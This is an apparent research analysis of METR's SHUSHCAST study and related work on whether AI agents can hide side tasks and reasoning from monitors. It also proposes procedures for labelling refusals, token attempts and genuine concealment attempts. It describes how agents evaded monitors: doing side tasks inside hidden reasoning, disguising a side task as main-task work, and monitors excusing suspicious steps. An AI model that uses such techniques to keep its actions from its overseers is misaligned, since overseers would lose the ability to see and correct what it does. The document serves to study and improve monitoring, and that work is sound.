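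It isn't clear how this fits with METR's finding that o3-pro almost always refused both harmful side tasks in the table above. If METR ran all nine side tasks equally often, those two would account for 22% of o3-pro's runs, which isn't rare. Perhaps "entirely" means that the agent declined the main task too, or perhaps o3-pro often objected at first and then went ahead. METR doesn't say which, and the difference matters for scoring because an agent that does only the main task hasn't tried to hide anything. If the agent objects but then does the side task, it has made an attempt, and METR's count of completed side tasks would rightly include it.

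The harmful side tasks are especially informative because each has a harmless counterpart of the same estimated length.

| Pair | o3-pro on the harmless version | o3-pro on the harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| Install software (2 minutes) | METR reports no particular pattern of refusal | Almost always refused |
| Run a tool (3 minutes) | Often refused | Almost always refused |

A person would need about as long for either version, so the extra refusals are probably due to the harm and not to difficulty. But harm can't be the whole explanation, because o3-pro also often refused to run the harmless tool. The instruction to be discreet may also have led to refusals. METR could check this by giving o3-pro the same side tasks without that instruction and seeing whether it still refuses to run the harmless tool.

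METR reports that o3-pro also almost always refused a third side task, which involves reversing a hash, a scrambled form in which computers often store passwords. METR's list of nine side tasks doesn't include this one, so either the list is incomplete or the refusal analysis covered a slightly different set of runs.

These refusals also undermine the claim that counting only completed side tasks controls for refusal rates. o3-pro did not refuse side tasks at random. When GPT-5 was the monitor, it caught nearly every agent that successfully ran the tool for finding security weaknesses. So a refusal by o3-pro often removes a run that a strong monitor would have caught easily, leaving the runs on which monitors do worse.

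In a hypothetical example, a monitor misses 40% of completed runs on the seven harmless side tasks and 5% on the two harmful ones. An agent that completes all nine equally often goes uncaught in 32% of its completed runs. A second agent is no better at hiding but refuses the two harmful tasks, so it goes uncaught in 40% and looks more dangerous despite being more scrupulous. Testers can avoid this problem by comparing agents on one side task at a time, which METR's charts allow for a few selected agents.

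The pairs are less useful for comparing how well agents hide harmless and harmful tasks. METR asked its monitors to look for any work unrelated to the main task, but it gave hacking and backdoors as examples. A monitor therefore has two reasons to flag an agent that looks for security weaknesses, but only one to flag an agent that generates an encryption key. A higher catch rate on the harmful task wouldn't show that the agent had hidden it less carefully.

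### How much the reasoning helped

METR also compared how often monitors caught an agent with and without access to its reasoning. These are the average catch rates after the July 2026 correction, with GPT-5 set to high reasoning effort:

| Agent | Reasoning hidden from monitor | Reasoning visible to monitor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-high | 52% | 80% | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% (summaries only) | 6 points |

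The introduction to METR's post still gives a gap of more than 50 points for GPT-5, based on the original catch rates of 39% and 92%. METR changed these rates to 30% and 88% about a week after publication, and then to the present figures in July. The effect is still large, but about half the size given in the introduction.

METR suggests two reasons why seeing the model's reasoning helped monitors less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with GPT-5. The monitors saw only summaries of Claude's reasoning, but all of GPT-5's. They also caught Claude often even without its reasoning, which left less room for improvement. The second reason doesn't seem to be enough on its own. With access to the reasoning, the share of GPT-5's runs that monitors missed fell from 48% to 20%, a drop of more than half. For Claude, the share fell from 28% to 22%, a drop of about a fifth. This comparison is rough, since the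 Claude runs that monitors missed may have been harder to catch.

METR warns that the two agents' figures are not directly comparable. They cover only runs in which the agent completed the side task and the monitor could process the transcript, and these runs differ between agents. The monitors may differ too, because OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5's reasoning and asked that only OpenAI's models monitor those transcripts. For runs with visible reasoning, data-retention rules also limited METR to main tasks that were already public, so there were fewer of these runs.

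The averages weight all monitors equally, including weak ones. A developer would presumably use the best monitor it could afford, so 80% isn't an estimate of what a well-run monitoring system would catch.

The 28 points measure how much a monitor gains from reading the thoughts of a model that mostly writes them down freely. METR had tried to get agents to guard their reasoning in a study from August 2025, but it didn't do so here. If a model could keep the side task out of its reasoning, the monitor's gain might be much smaller.

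### Few real disguises

METR read the transcripts and found few cases where an agent really disguised the side task. In one, o3-pro passed it off as ordinary work on the main task so well that every monitor gave it a low suspicion score. Agents acted openly far more often. Even GPT-5, with its reasoning hidden, ran a suspicious tool twice and then displayed part of the output, which made it more obvious what it was doing. METR says it is therefore unclear how well the results would apply to agents that more often hid their behavior competently.

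When GPT-5 failed as a monitor, the agent had usually been able to do most of the side task in its hidden reasoning. For example, it might count the fruits there and then only have to write a number in a file. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could reasonably be expected to catch this. The agent needs little skill at disguise because so little of its work on the side task is visible. Yet such a run counts as uncaught, just as o3-pro's much more inventive one does.

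METR wants future tests to separate the ability to take forbidden actions unnoticed from the ability to do "silent computation", or reasoning that an observer can't see. The distinction matters because a perfect monitor could in principle always detect an action that changes the environment, but couldn't always tell from a transcript that a model had deliberately done badly on a test. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its monitoring researchers have since begun to study whether models can tamper with evaluations, including how to measure the models' ability to reason about tampering.

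In some other runs, the monitor saw the side task and excused it. GPT-4o noticed an agent running the tool for finding security weaknesses, but decided this could be part of the main task. GPT-5 let through an agent that wrote the required phrase into a file, checked that it was there and then added it again. GPT-5 described the notes as harmless record-keeping and gave a score of 0.03. METR thinks a person would probably have found the agent's behaviour suspicious.

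METR didn't test people, and the evidence from SHADE-Arena is discouraging. Kutasov and colleagues had human annotators rate 32 transcripts. The annotators scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.86 on the same transcripts. The annotators weren't reading SHUSHCAST runs, so METR may still be right about those.

### Noisy thresholds

About six innocent runs determined each of METR's thresholds, so the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 9%, even if all 120 innocent runs were independent. They weren't fully independent, because they came from at most six main tasks. A monitor that happened to get a lenient threshold would catch fewer side tasks than an equally good monitor with a strict one.

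METR resampled its runs many times to measure how much uncertainty the thresholds add to percent uncaught. When it kept the thresholds fixed, the 95% intervals were at most about 10 percentage points wide. When it recalculated the threshold each time, the widest were about 50 points, too wide to tell a good monitor from a poor one. The broad trends across many pairs of agents and monitors are more believable than the result for any one pair.

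METR's intervals are wide, but the resampling doesn't account for the choice of side tasks, so they don't show how much the results might have differed with another nine. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) reuses SHUSHCAST and measures the share of completed side tasks that the monitor catches, but it checks the false positive rate on innocent runs that weren't used to set the threshold.

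### Transcripts the monitor couldn't read

METR gave a score of 0 to transcripts that the monitor couldn't read. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the monitor, this alone could produce a percent uncaught of up to 23%, if the agent completed the side task in all of those runs.

The zeros may also have affected the thresholds. If GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed to read 23% of the innocent runs, a threshold that flags 5% of all innocent runs flags about 6.5% of those the model did read. This would make the monitor look slightly better on the shorter transcripts, even though the unread ones made it look worse overall.

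The catch rates with and without reasoning don't have this problem, because METR left unread runs out of them, whereas percent uncaught counts those runs as misses. Subtracting a catch rate from 100% therefore doesn't give percent uncaught, both because of this difference and because of the failed side tasks.

Most of the unread transcripts included the agent's reasoning, so METR did a separate analysis using only runs that every monitor could process. In those runs, every monitor caught agents more easily when their reasoning was visible. METR cautions that these runs are shorter, which it suspects makes them easier to monitor, and that the runs with hidden reasoning were not the same as those with visible reasoning. It also says its trend for agents with visible reasoning might change significantly if GPT-3.5 Turbo could read all the transcripts.

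METR planned to fix this by splitting long transcripts into pieces. That would help with transcripts that don't fit, but monitors can also do badly on transcripts that fit. METR noticed that some of the weaker monitors were more likely to overlook a side task when the main task was long. For example, GPT-4o missed an agent that stopped halfway through a machine learning task to solve a maths puzzle, and gave the run a score of 0.

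*The Oversight Gap* (2026) found a much more severe version of this problem when it varied the length of agents' transcripts from 2 to 64 turns. In one test condition, two of the seven monitors were nearly perfect on short transcripts but barely better than chance on long ones. Their results on the short transcripts gave no sign of this drop. METR's count of unread runs can't detect this kind of failure, because the monitor still returns a score.

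## Experiments that ask a model to disguise its reasoning

An earlier METR study, published in August 2025, pressed models harder than SHUSHCAST did to hide their reasoning. Its models are now several generations old, so its numbers are out of date. In its most lopsided result, monitors caught nearly every run. That result has at least four possible explanations, with very different implications for monitoring.

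### Science questions in disguise

METR repeated part of a Google DeepMind experiment with other companies' models. A model, called the actor, gets a hard multiple-choice question in biology, chemistry or physics. It has to answer correctly while making its reasoning look as though it belongs to a different subject. A monitor reads the actor's text and rates how likely it is to contain reasoning from a second subject. The actors were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The monitors were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

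The test needs questions that a model must reason through in writing to answer well. If a model can answer immediately, it may not need its written reasoning and could disguise it without doing worse. From a pool of 546 questions, METR kept the 152 on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did more than 50% better when it reasoned first than when it answered immediately. Google DeepMind had earlier used a stricter filter, trying 20 different prompts for an immediate answer and taking the best result, which left 59 questions for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of METR's 152 questions may therefore not require written reasoning, especially for the other two actors, since METR chose the questions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results.

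Google DeepMind's monitors wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of ordinary runs, but METR's flagged far more. METR therefore had each monitor give a score between 0 and 1 and chose the threshold that came closest to a 5% false positive rate. These thresholds varied a lot. Some false alarms arose because the sciences overlap. In one ordinary run, an actor mentioned two chemicals used in the biological lab technique it was discussing, and the monitor reported chemistry reasoning with 75% confidence.

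METR measures how well a monitor separates disguised runs from ordinary ones using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen disguised run a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, averaged 0.822 as a monitor, which means it would put about 18 in 100 such pairs in the wrong order. The average for o3 was 0.943, or about 6 wrong in 100.

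The AUROC summarizes a monitor's performance across all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show how many disguised runs the monitor catches at any one of them. If the scores of ordinary and disguised runs followed two bell curves of equal width, then at a 5% false positive rate a monitor with an AUROC of 0.822 would catch about 37% of disguised runs, and one with an AUROC of 0.943 would catch about 72%. Real scores may not follow such curves, but the difference between the two monitors in practice could be much larger than the difference between their AUROCs.

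METR also found that the actors could not evade even monitors weaker than themselves without losing much of their accuracy. This is encouraging for monitoring, because a model gains little by hiding its reasoning if it then gets the science wrong. The loss also suggests that the actors tried, since a half-hearted attempt should have barely reduced accuracy. But a model that stopped working on the problem and wrote plausible filler about another subject would lose accuracy too. Comparing the model's accuracy with disguised reasoning to its accuracy when it answers immediately can help detect this. If the two are the same, the reasoning has stopped contributing to the answer.

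The results probably understate both how well the actors can disguise their reasoning and how well the monitors can detect it. METR reused the disguise instructions that had worked best for Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of developing new ones for its own actors, and it did little to improve its monitors' performance. It also calls the task unrealistic, which is partly why it moved on to tests with a main task and a side task.

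### Plans announced in the trace

In the runs described so far, reasoning mode was off, and the actors wrote their reasoning as part of an ordinary response. METR then switched reasoning mode on for the two Claude models; GPT-4o has no such mode. The actor wrote a reasoning trace before its answer, and the monitor read both. Monitors caught the actor in almost every run, because it began its trace by stating its plan to disguise its reasoning.

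This catch rate is nearly perfect, but it is weak evidence that the monitor is skilled. Anyone who reads the opening lines of such a trace can tell what the model is trying to do. The monitor never had to see through the disguise that followed, so the runs don't show whether it could have.

One explanation is that the models tried to disguise their reasoning but couldn't control their traces. They may have been able to shape an answer as instructed but not to keep the plan out of the text before it. In that case, the monitor will keep its advantage only until the models learn to do this in training.

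Alternatively, the models may have applied the instruction only to the answer. The instruction covered the whole reasoning process, but it came from a setting with only one text to disguise. With both a trace and an answer, a model could use the trace as scratch paper to prepare the disguise. In that case, the monitor succeeded because it read text the model hadn't tried to disguise, and a clearer instruction might be enough to make the monitor fail.

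The models may also have been able to leave the plan out but reasoned openly anyway, from habit or because their training favours openness. In that case the test measured propensity rather than capability, and a model with the same skills but a different disposition might evade the monitor.

Finally, the models may have just restated the instruction and made no real effort to follow it, in which case catching them is weak evidence that the monitor works.

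METR's explanation is that training gives models no incentive to follow instructions in their chain of thought. This best fits a model that can't control its reasoning, since a model is unlikely to get good at something that training never rewards. But it also fits a model that applies instructions only to its answer, because training may have rewarded only the answer.

### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

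The four explanations predict different results in other tests, at least roughly:

| Explanation | Harmless instruction about the trace | Request to hide that clearly includes the trace | Disguise in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control of the trace | Mostly fails | Still states the plan | Serious |
| Instruction applied only to the answer | Mostly follows it | Stops stating the plan | Serious |
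| Open disclosure | Mostly follows it | Still states the plan | Either |
| Token attempt | Follows it if that is easy | May go either way | Poor |

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) already provides some evidence on the harmless instructions. It gave six open-weight models instructions such as to write only in capital letters, avoid commas or use a certain language. With the same questions, it tested each instruction once on the trace and once on the answer. On average, the models complied 57.3% of the time in the answer but only 15.6% of the time in the trace. The 15.6% includes some compliance by chance, because one of the six types of instruction was a word limit, set so that a model ignoring it would still meet it about 20% of the time.

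These instructions referred explicitly to the reasoning and gave the models nothing to disclose, so the low figure suggests a lack of control. However, none of the six was a Claude model, and the results behind the average varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 always used the requested language in its trace, but no model ever managed to write its trace in capitals.

Capital letters may also be the wrong comparison, because keeping quiet about a plan means leaving something out of the trace, which may take a different skill from changing how the trace looks. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared 12 models on eight harmless instructions. Models that were good at omitting a given word also tended to be good at avoiding the first person, but they were, if anything, slightly worse at adding things to the trace or changing its style. This is weak evidence because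 it comes from only 12 models. Still, a tester who wants to interpret an announced plan would do better to ask the model to leave a harmless word out of its trace than to write in capitals.

A model that fails to follow an instruction may still have been affected by it in a way that doesn't show in the text. For two open models and four instructions, Van Deventer and colleagues measured how likely each model was to begin its trace in a compliant way, with and without the instruction. The instruction raised that probability in every case, but the probability stayed below 0.25%. If the same is true of METR's actors, the instruction may have had some effect even when they stated their plan openly. A small shift in probability doesn't show that the models were trying to comply.

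People disagree about whether low compliance shows inability, even when the instructions are harmless. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 followed instructions about its chain of thought slightly less often than earlier models, and said this increased its confidence in monitoring. The blogger Zvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that this "assumes facts not in evidence", namely that the model tried to control its reasoning and failed. He suggests that the model may not care what a user wants from its chain of thought, and says he has seen no proposals for how to find out.

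Kwon and colleagues' comparison partly addresses this objection. A model that follows an instruction in its answer but not in its trace isn't indifferent to the user in general. But it could be indifferent to what the user wants from the trace, and compliance rates alone can't distinguish that from an inability to control it.

In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested 11 more recent models without asking them to hide anything. The models mostly wrote out how they had decoded a hint, even when they could have decoded it without writing anything. Their openness therefore seems to be partly a habit, which a model might drop if asked.

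METR warns against generalising from the plans that models announced in its experiments. Its prompts explicitly gave the models a plan, and their training leads them to think plans through in the trace. A model with a subtler goal, or one that a developer had trained against a monitor, might not state its plan. METR also says that models already had some ability to hide their use of a clue in the trace, though not when they needed the reasoning to work out the answer. It wants future studies to elicit hiding by means other than simple prompting. More recent models may also behave differently. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

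### The same tasks with and without a request to hide

METR's ordinary runs were useful for setting thresholds, but they contained no hidden subject for the monitor to find, so they can't show how often the monitor would have caught the hidden content if nobody had asked the model to disguise it. To measure that, a tester needs two groups of runs, or arms, with the same main and side tasks. In one arm, the model just gets both tasks. In the other, it is also asked to hide the side task. The tester still uses innocent runs to set the threshold.

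The difference in catch rates is the effect of the request. If the monitor catches fewer completed side tasks in the arm with the request, the model has probably changed its behaviour in a way that helps it hide. If the catch rate stays the same, the model may have lacked control or made no effort, and the tester needs the comparisons above to tell which. The catch rate may rise if the model repeats the request in its trace, as the models Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested often did.

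Each arm also needs a completion rate. Zolkowski, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?*, found that requests for concealment cut two Claude models' success on side tasks by 32 to 45 percentage points. When completion falls that far, the conditional and overall evasion rates can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

| | Without a request to hide | With a request to hide |
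|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Completed side tasks | 80 | 40 |
| Completed side tasks that the monitor misses | 8 | 6 |
| Evasions as a share of completed side tasks | 10% | 15% |
| Evasions as a share of all runs | 8% | 6% |

The monitor missed a larger share of the side tasks that the model completed, but the model completed the side task half as often. The monitor would have had to miss twice the original share for the model to complete the side task undetected as often as before.

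Completion rates also help distinguish hiding from giving up. If a model drops the side task when asked to hide it, the monitor has nothing to find, and suspicion scores fall across all runs, which can look like successful concealment. Yong and colleagues checked for this in a model they had trained to control its reasoning. A request to hide the side task made the model much harder to monitor but lowered completion only slightly, so they concluded that the model was following the request and not abandoning the task.

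A large fall in completion is harder to interpret. Concealment may interfere with the work, or the model may refuse more often when a request sounds deceptive. The model may also fail mainly on the hard side tasks, which brings back the selection problem. The tester therefore has to compare the arms task by task and examine the failed runs.

Accuracy could also help explain the announced plans. If a model states its plan and then does much worse on the science questions than without the request, it was probably disguising its reasoning as it worked rather than making a token attempt. If its accuracy holds up, it probably either made no effort or solved the problem openly in the trace and disguised only the answer. Showing the monitor the answer without the trace would help distinguish these two cases.

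## How transcripts are sorted by effort, and how far the labels can be trusted

All of these comparisons depend on somebody reading a transcript and deciding whether the model refused, made only a token effort or really tried. Two careful readers can disagree, and any mistake carries over into the denominator of the conditional evasion rate.

Researchers who test whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks have also had to work out whether an agent that did no harm declined the task or tried and failed. Their benchmarks don't measure hidden reasoning, so the results aren't evidence about monitors. But they show how much scores can depend on the sorting rule.

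### Precedents from tests of harmful behaviour

Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEARENA*, gave harmful tasks to agents that operate websites and sorted the runs into four levels, according to whether the agent refused at once, started and then refused, tried and failed, or completed the task. GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 34.7% of the harmful tasks and attempted or completed 68.7%, so it failed at about half of what it tried. It refused less than a third of the tasks, but a reader who saw only the completion rate could easily assume it had refused about two thirds. The scheme has no level for a half-hearted try, which would count as an ordinary failure.

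AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, scores refusal and harm separately. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, explains that a language model acting as judge reads every message the agent writes, because an agent may refuse only after it has used a few tools. A refusal in any message marks the whole run as refused. A separate score from 0 to 1 gives partial credit for how much of the task the agent carried out.

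These two scores can reveal runs that were neither refusals nor real efforts. In Yildirim's tests, GPT-5 mini refused 44.3% of the harmful tasks and had an average harm score of 16% across all of them. Even if every refused run scored zero, the others averaged only about 29%. The same model scored around 75% on harmless versions of the tasks, so something besides open refusal probably lowered its score. It may have appeared to comply without really trying, the judge may not have labeled some polite evasions as refusals, or the harmful versions may have been harder to complete. The two scores can't distinguish these possibilities.

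Some researchers also report the harm score for non-refused runs alone. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) reports it for GPT-4o before and after adding a safety procedure that has the model check risky actions and gives it an explicit way to refuse. The model's overall harm score on AgentHarm fell from 0.31 to 0.07, while its score on non-refused runs rose from 0.31 to 0.67. With the procedure, the model refused 92% of the harmful tasks, so the 0.67 comes from the 8% it still took on. Someone who saw only the scores for non-refused runs would wrongly conclude that the procedure had made the model more dangerous.

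The starting figure of 0.31 is also doubtful. Without the procedure, the recorded refusal rate on harmful tasks was zero for both GPT-4o and GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scored only 0.11 on those tasks, compared with 0.68 on harmless ones. GPT-5 is unlikely to have tried every harmful task and done so badly, so the count probably missed refusals that the models expressed in ordinary text. If it did, the 0.31 includes unrecorded refusals, and part of the rise to 0.67 comes from the labelling.

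*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as coding agents on 716 tasks, for a total of 9,308 runs. It first establishes whether the agent did any damage, mostly with fixed rules. A judge model then decides whether the agent finished the job, stopped because of a safety concern or failed. The combinations of these two results give six labels. If an agent refuses before doing damage, another check determines whether it could have done the job safely. If so, the run is labelled "incapable", like an ordinary failure, rather than "safe refusal". This rule is meant to deny credit to a model that refuses everything.

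This check affected 233 runs. Hu and colleagues report that counting them as safe refusals instead would lower the overall harm rate only from 73.8% to 71.8% and barely change the ranking of the models. But it would more than double the number of safe refusals, from 206 to 439. That matters to a tester who needs to remove all refusals from a hiding test, justified or not, because borrowing SABER's labels would put 233 of the 439 among the failures.

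Sometimes most runs fit no category. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, October 2026) tested scientific agents on harmful chemistry requests. Of 150 responses from DrugAgent running on the model GPT-6-Luna, 2 (1.3%) were harmful and 13 (8.7%) were refusals, so at least 135 were neither. According to the paper, the two figures come from different evaluators, a keyword search for refusals and judge models for harm, and don't establish what the remaining responses contain. GPT-6-Luna on its own gave harmful answers at a similar rate, 2.7%, but refused 46% of the time. If a hiding test produced results like DrugAgent's, a low evasion rate would be almost impossible to interpret until somebody had read the other 90%.

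A label can also depend on the outcome it is supposed to explain. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) counts refusals differently on two sets of cybersecurity tasks. On one set, hacking challenges, a run counts as refused only if it also failed. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 11 of 117 runs (9.4%) and the other 106 counted as refusals, so its success rate excluding refusals was 100%. This rate is partly a result of the rule, which excludes runs where the model objected and then failed but keeps those where it objected and then succeeded.

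Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 hacking runs before using any tools. Kassianik and colleagues attribute its 0% score to a policy filter and don't treat it as evidence that the model lacked the capability. It earned 88.4% of the points on their defensive tasks. Their count of refusals includes runs that the provider's content filter stopped. A test of whether models can hide their reasoning should record those runs separately, because a filter can end a run before the model shows what it would do.

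The benchmarks disagree most visibly about an agent that starts a task and then refuses to go on:

| Benchmark | Label for that run |
|---|---|
| SafeArena | Delayed refusal |
| AgentHarm | Refused, possibly with partial credit for harm |
| SABER | "Late refusal" if it had already done damage, otherwise "safe refusal" or "incapable" |
| Kassianik and colleagues, hacking | Refused only if the run failed |
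| Kassianik and colleagues, defence | Refused, but it keeps any points from a later correct answer |

The closest precedent for token attempts comes from research on chatbots. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts replies into direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance. A partially compliant reply appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and never openly refuses. The paper treats it as a kind of refusal, which makes sense when the concern is whether the user gets harmful information. In a hiding test it is better to separate token attempts from refusals, because a token attempt may leave a side task for the monitor to find. A labeller can also see that a reply is vague but not whether the vagueness is deliberate, since a weak model doing its best could have written the same thing.

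### A labelling procedure

The following procedure combines these precedents and is not a published standard. It sorts runs only by effort. The tester adds the outcome afterwards, using the monitor's verdict and a check on the side task.

| Class | Definition | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | A provider's filter or a technical fault ended the run before the model responded to the instruction. | If the model had already begun hiding something, label what it did up to that point. |
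| Refusal | The model declines the side task or declines to hide it. | If it objects and then complies anyway, label what it did next. If it does the side task but openly refuses to hide it, record a partial refusal. |
| Token attempt | The model accepts the instruction but makes no serious effort to hide the side task or to do it. | One reassuring sentence next to an openly performed side task is still a token attempt. |
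| Genuine attempt | The model works on the side task and takes at least one step that makes sense mainly as a way of keeping it from the monitor. | A clumsy disguise counts. So does an attempt that the model abandons halfway, but record the later refusal too. |
| No sign of an attempt | The transcript contains neither a refusal nor visible effort to hide anything. | If the model merely quotes the instruction and then does only the main task, the run belongs here. |
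| Unclear | The transcript supports two classes about equally well. | Don't use this class to avoid a difficult decision that the definitions settle. |

Whether to count an abandoned attempt is a judgement call. It counts here because the monitor had something to catch, at least for a while. A tester who prefers another rule can apply it later, as long as the labels record both the attempt and its abandonment.

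Clumsiness is the other hard case, because low effort and low skill can look the same. Comparing the run with what the model can do in easier conditions may help. Tur and colleagues pair each harmful task with a harmless one that needs similar skills, and calculate one of their safety scores only from pairs in which the agent completed the harmless task. A tester could likewise give the model the side task openly, without a main task. If the model always completes a three-minute side task this way but fails it in the hiding test, it probably doesn't lack the skill for the task itself. It might still be bad at doing two things at once, so the failure is a reason to look harder for a token attempt but doesn't prove there was one.

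The labeller should be given the full prompt, chain of thought, actions and final answer, even if the monitor saw only some of these. It shouldn't be given the monitor's score, because a disguise looks less clever in hindsight when the monitor caught it than when it got through. A labeller with the score would tend to mark genuine attempts that were caught as token attempts, which would raise the conditional evasion rate. For the same reason, the labeller shouldn't be told whether the side task succeeded, although this will often be clear from the transcript.

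Two labellers should read each transcript independently and note the passage that decided the label. They can be people or language models, but two copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. Neither should be the monitor or the model under test, a rule that METR's refusal labels didn't always follow. They should describe what the model did without judging why, since motives are hard to establish even when a model switches off its own monitoring. If the two disagree, a third reader decides, and a run that is still in dispute is labelled "unclear". The tester should keep the original labels, because the agreement statistic has to be calculated from them.

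The unclear runs also belong in the results. Suppose 8 of 20 genuine attempts evaded the monitor, as did 2 of 6 unclear runs. Without the unclear runs, the success rate among genuine attempts is 40%. It rises to 45% (10 of 22) if only the two unclear runs that evaded the monitor were genuine attempts, and falls to 33% (8 of 24) if only the other four were. Publishing this range shows how much the result depends on transcripts that nobody could classify.

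### Agreement between labellers

Raw agreement is a poor guide to label reliability when one class is rare. Suppose two people read 200 transcripts and decide whether each contains a genuine attempt. Both see an attempt in 14 transcripts, and neither sees one in 174. The first person alone sees an attempt in 6 transcripts, and the second alone sees one in another 6. They agree on 188 of 200, or 94%.

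But each of them found an attempt in only 10% of the transcripts. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would both have said "attempt" 1% of the time and both have said "no attempt" 81% of the time, so they would have agreed on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers got beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

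The two labelers agreed on 94% of transcripts, but they would have agreed on 82% by chance. Kappa corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance would produce. Here it is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. This describes agreement on the transcripts that matter better than 94% does. At least one labeler saw an attempt in 26 transcripts, and both saw one in only 14 of those.

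For SABER, three people independently assigned the six labels to 100 runs. Hu and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among all three, of 0.698 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.78). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two labellers, ranged from 0.63 to 0.84 across the pairs, and from 0.78 to 0.96 when they only had to judge whether a run was harmful. So people found it easier to agree on whether damage had occurred than on how to classify the rest of the agent's behaviour. Labelling effort is closer to the harder task, so a tester should probably expect agreement nearer the lower figures.

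Hu and colleagues also had people check 360 labels that a language model had helped assign, and the checkers agreed with 350 (97%). This figure isn't comparable to the 0.698, because it doesn't subtract chance agreement and because accepting a plausible label is easier than independently picking the same one out of six. A tester who reports only this kind of check will make the labels look more reliable than they are.

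In one of the ten runs with disputed labels, an agent had quoted a dangerous command in a diagnostic message without running it. The automatic label treated the run as harmful, and the human auditor didn't. The same mistake can happen in a hiding test, because models often quote the instruction to hide something, and a hurried labeller may take the quotation for a plan. In another of SABER's borderline cases, two agents ran the same booby-trapped script and deleted the same data. GPT-5.4 worked out what had happened and stopped because of the risk, so its run counts as a late refusal. Ling-flash-2.0 misdiagnosed the missing data and gave up, so its run counts as accidental harm. The labels differ because they depend on what each agent showed it had understood. An agent that understood the problem but kept quiet about it would probably also be labelled as causing accidental harm.

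The two labellers can also agree on a wrong label. If a disguise fools them both, they will agree that the transcript contains no attempt, and kappa will go up.

### When the labeller makes ordinary mistakes

Suppose a test has 200 runs, of which 20 are genuine attempts. The labeller correctly identifies 90% of genuine attempts (its sensitivity) and 95% of the other runs (its specificity). It therefore finds 18 of the 20 attempts, but also mislabels 9 of the other 180 runs as attempts. A third of the 27 labelled attempts are false, even though the labeller is right about nearly 95% of all runs, because there are nine times as many runs without an attempt as with one.

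If 8 of the 20 real attempts evaded the monitor, the true conditional rate is 40%. If the labeller misses successes and failures equally often, and none of the 9 false attempts includes a completed side task, the tester will on average count 7.2 successes among 27 attempts and report a rate of about 27%.

A tester who knows the labeller's error rates can correct for them. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

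true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The labelled share is 27 out of 200, or 13.5%. The formula gives (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%, which is the correct 20 attempts. The successes need their own correction. None of them is false in this example, so dividing 7.2 by the sensitivity of 90% gives 8, and the conditional rate is 40% again. This method corrects the totals, but it can't identify which 9 of the 27 runs have the wrong label.

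The error rates are estimates, and when attempts are rare, the calculated number of genuine attempts depends heavily on the specificity. Suppose the tester measured specificity on 100 runs known to contain no attempt, and the labeller wrongly marked 5 of them as attempts. The 95% interval for the rate of false attempts runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. Across that interval, the formula's result falls from 27 genuine attempts to 6. A rate above 13.5% would make the result negative.

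Measured specificity also depends on which runs the tester uses. Innocent runs are convenient because the model was given nothing to hide, so nearly any "attempt" found there must be false. But they overstate specificity for refusals and token attempts, which are the runs most likely to fool a labeller because they mention the hidden task. Error rates may also differ between models, since some write much more openly than others, so a correction based on one model's transcripts could make another model's results less accurate.

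### The best concealment leaves no sign of an attempt

The correction also assumes that the labeller misses successful and failed attempts equally often, which is doubtful for hidden reasoning. A labeller who judges effort from the chain of thought looks for signs that the model is hiding something. Models that announced their plan to disguise their reasoning were easy to label. A model that hides well leaves fewer signs, and if it hides perfectly, its transcript looks like an innocent run. The labeller then records no attempt, the monitor finds nothing suspicious, and the tester counts the transcript as correctly passed.

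Suppose again that a model makes 20 genuine attempts and evades the monitor in 8 of them. The labeller recognises 95% of the 12 failures as attempts but only half of the 8 successes. On average it finds 11.4 failures and 4 successes, which gives a success rate of 4 out of 15.4, or about 26%, instead of the true 40%. Ordinary mistakes produced almost the same wrong answer earlier by adding runs that didn't belong in the denominator. This error needs a different remedy because it comes from leaving out genuine attempts.

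The size of the error depends on how the two detection rates compare:

measured odds of success = true odds × (share of successes recognised / share of failures recognised)

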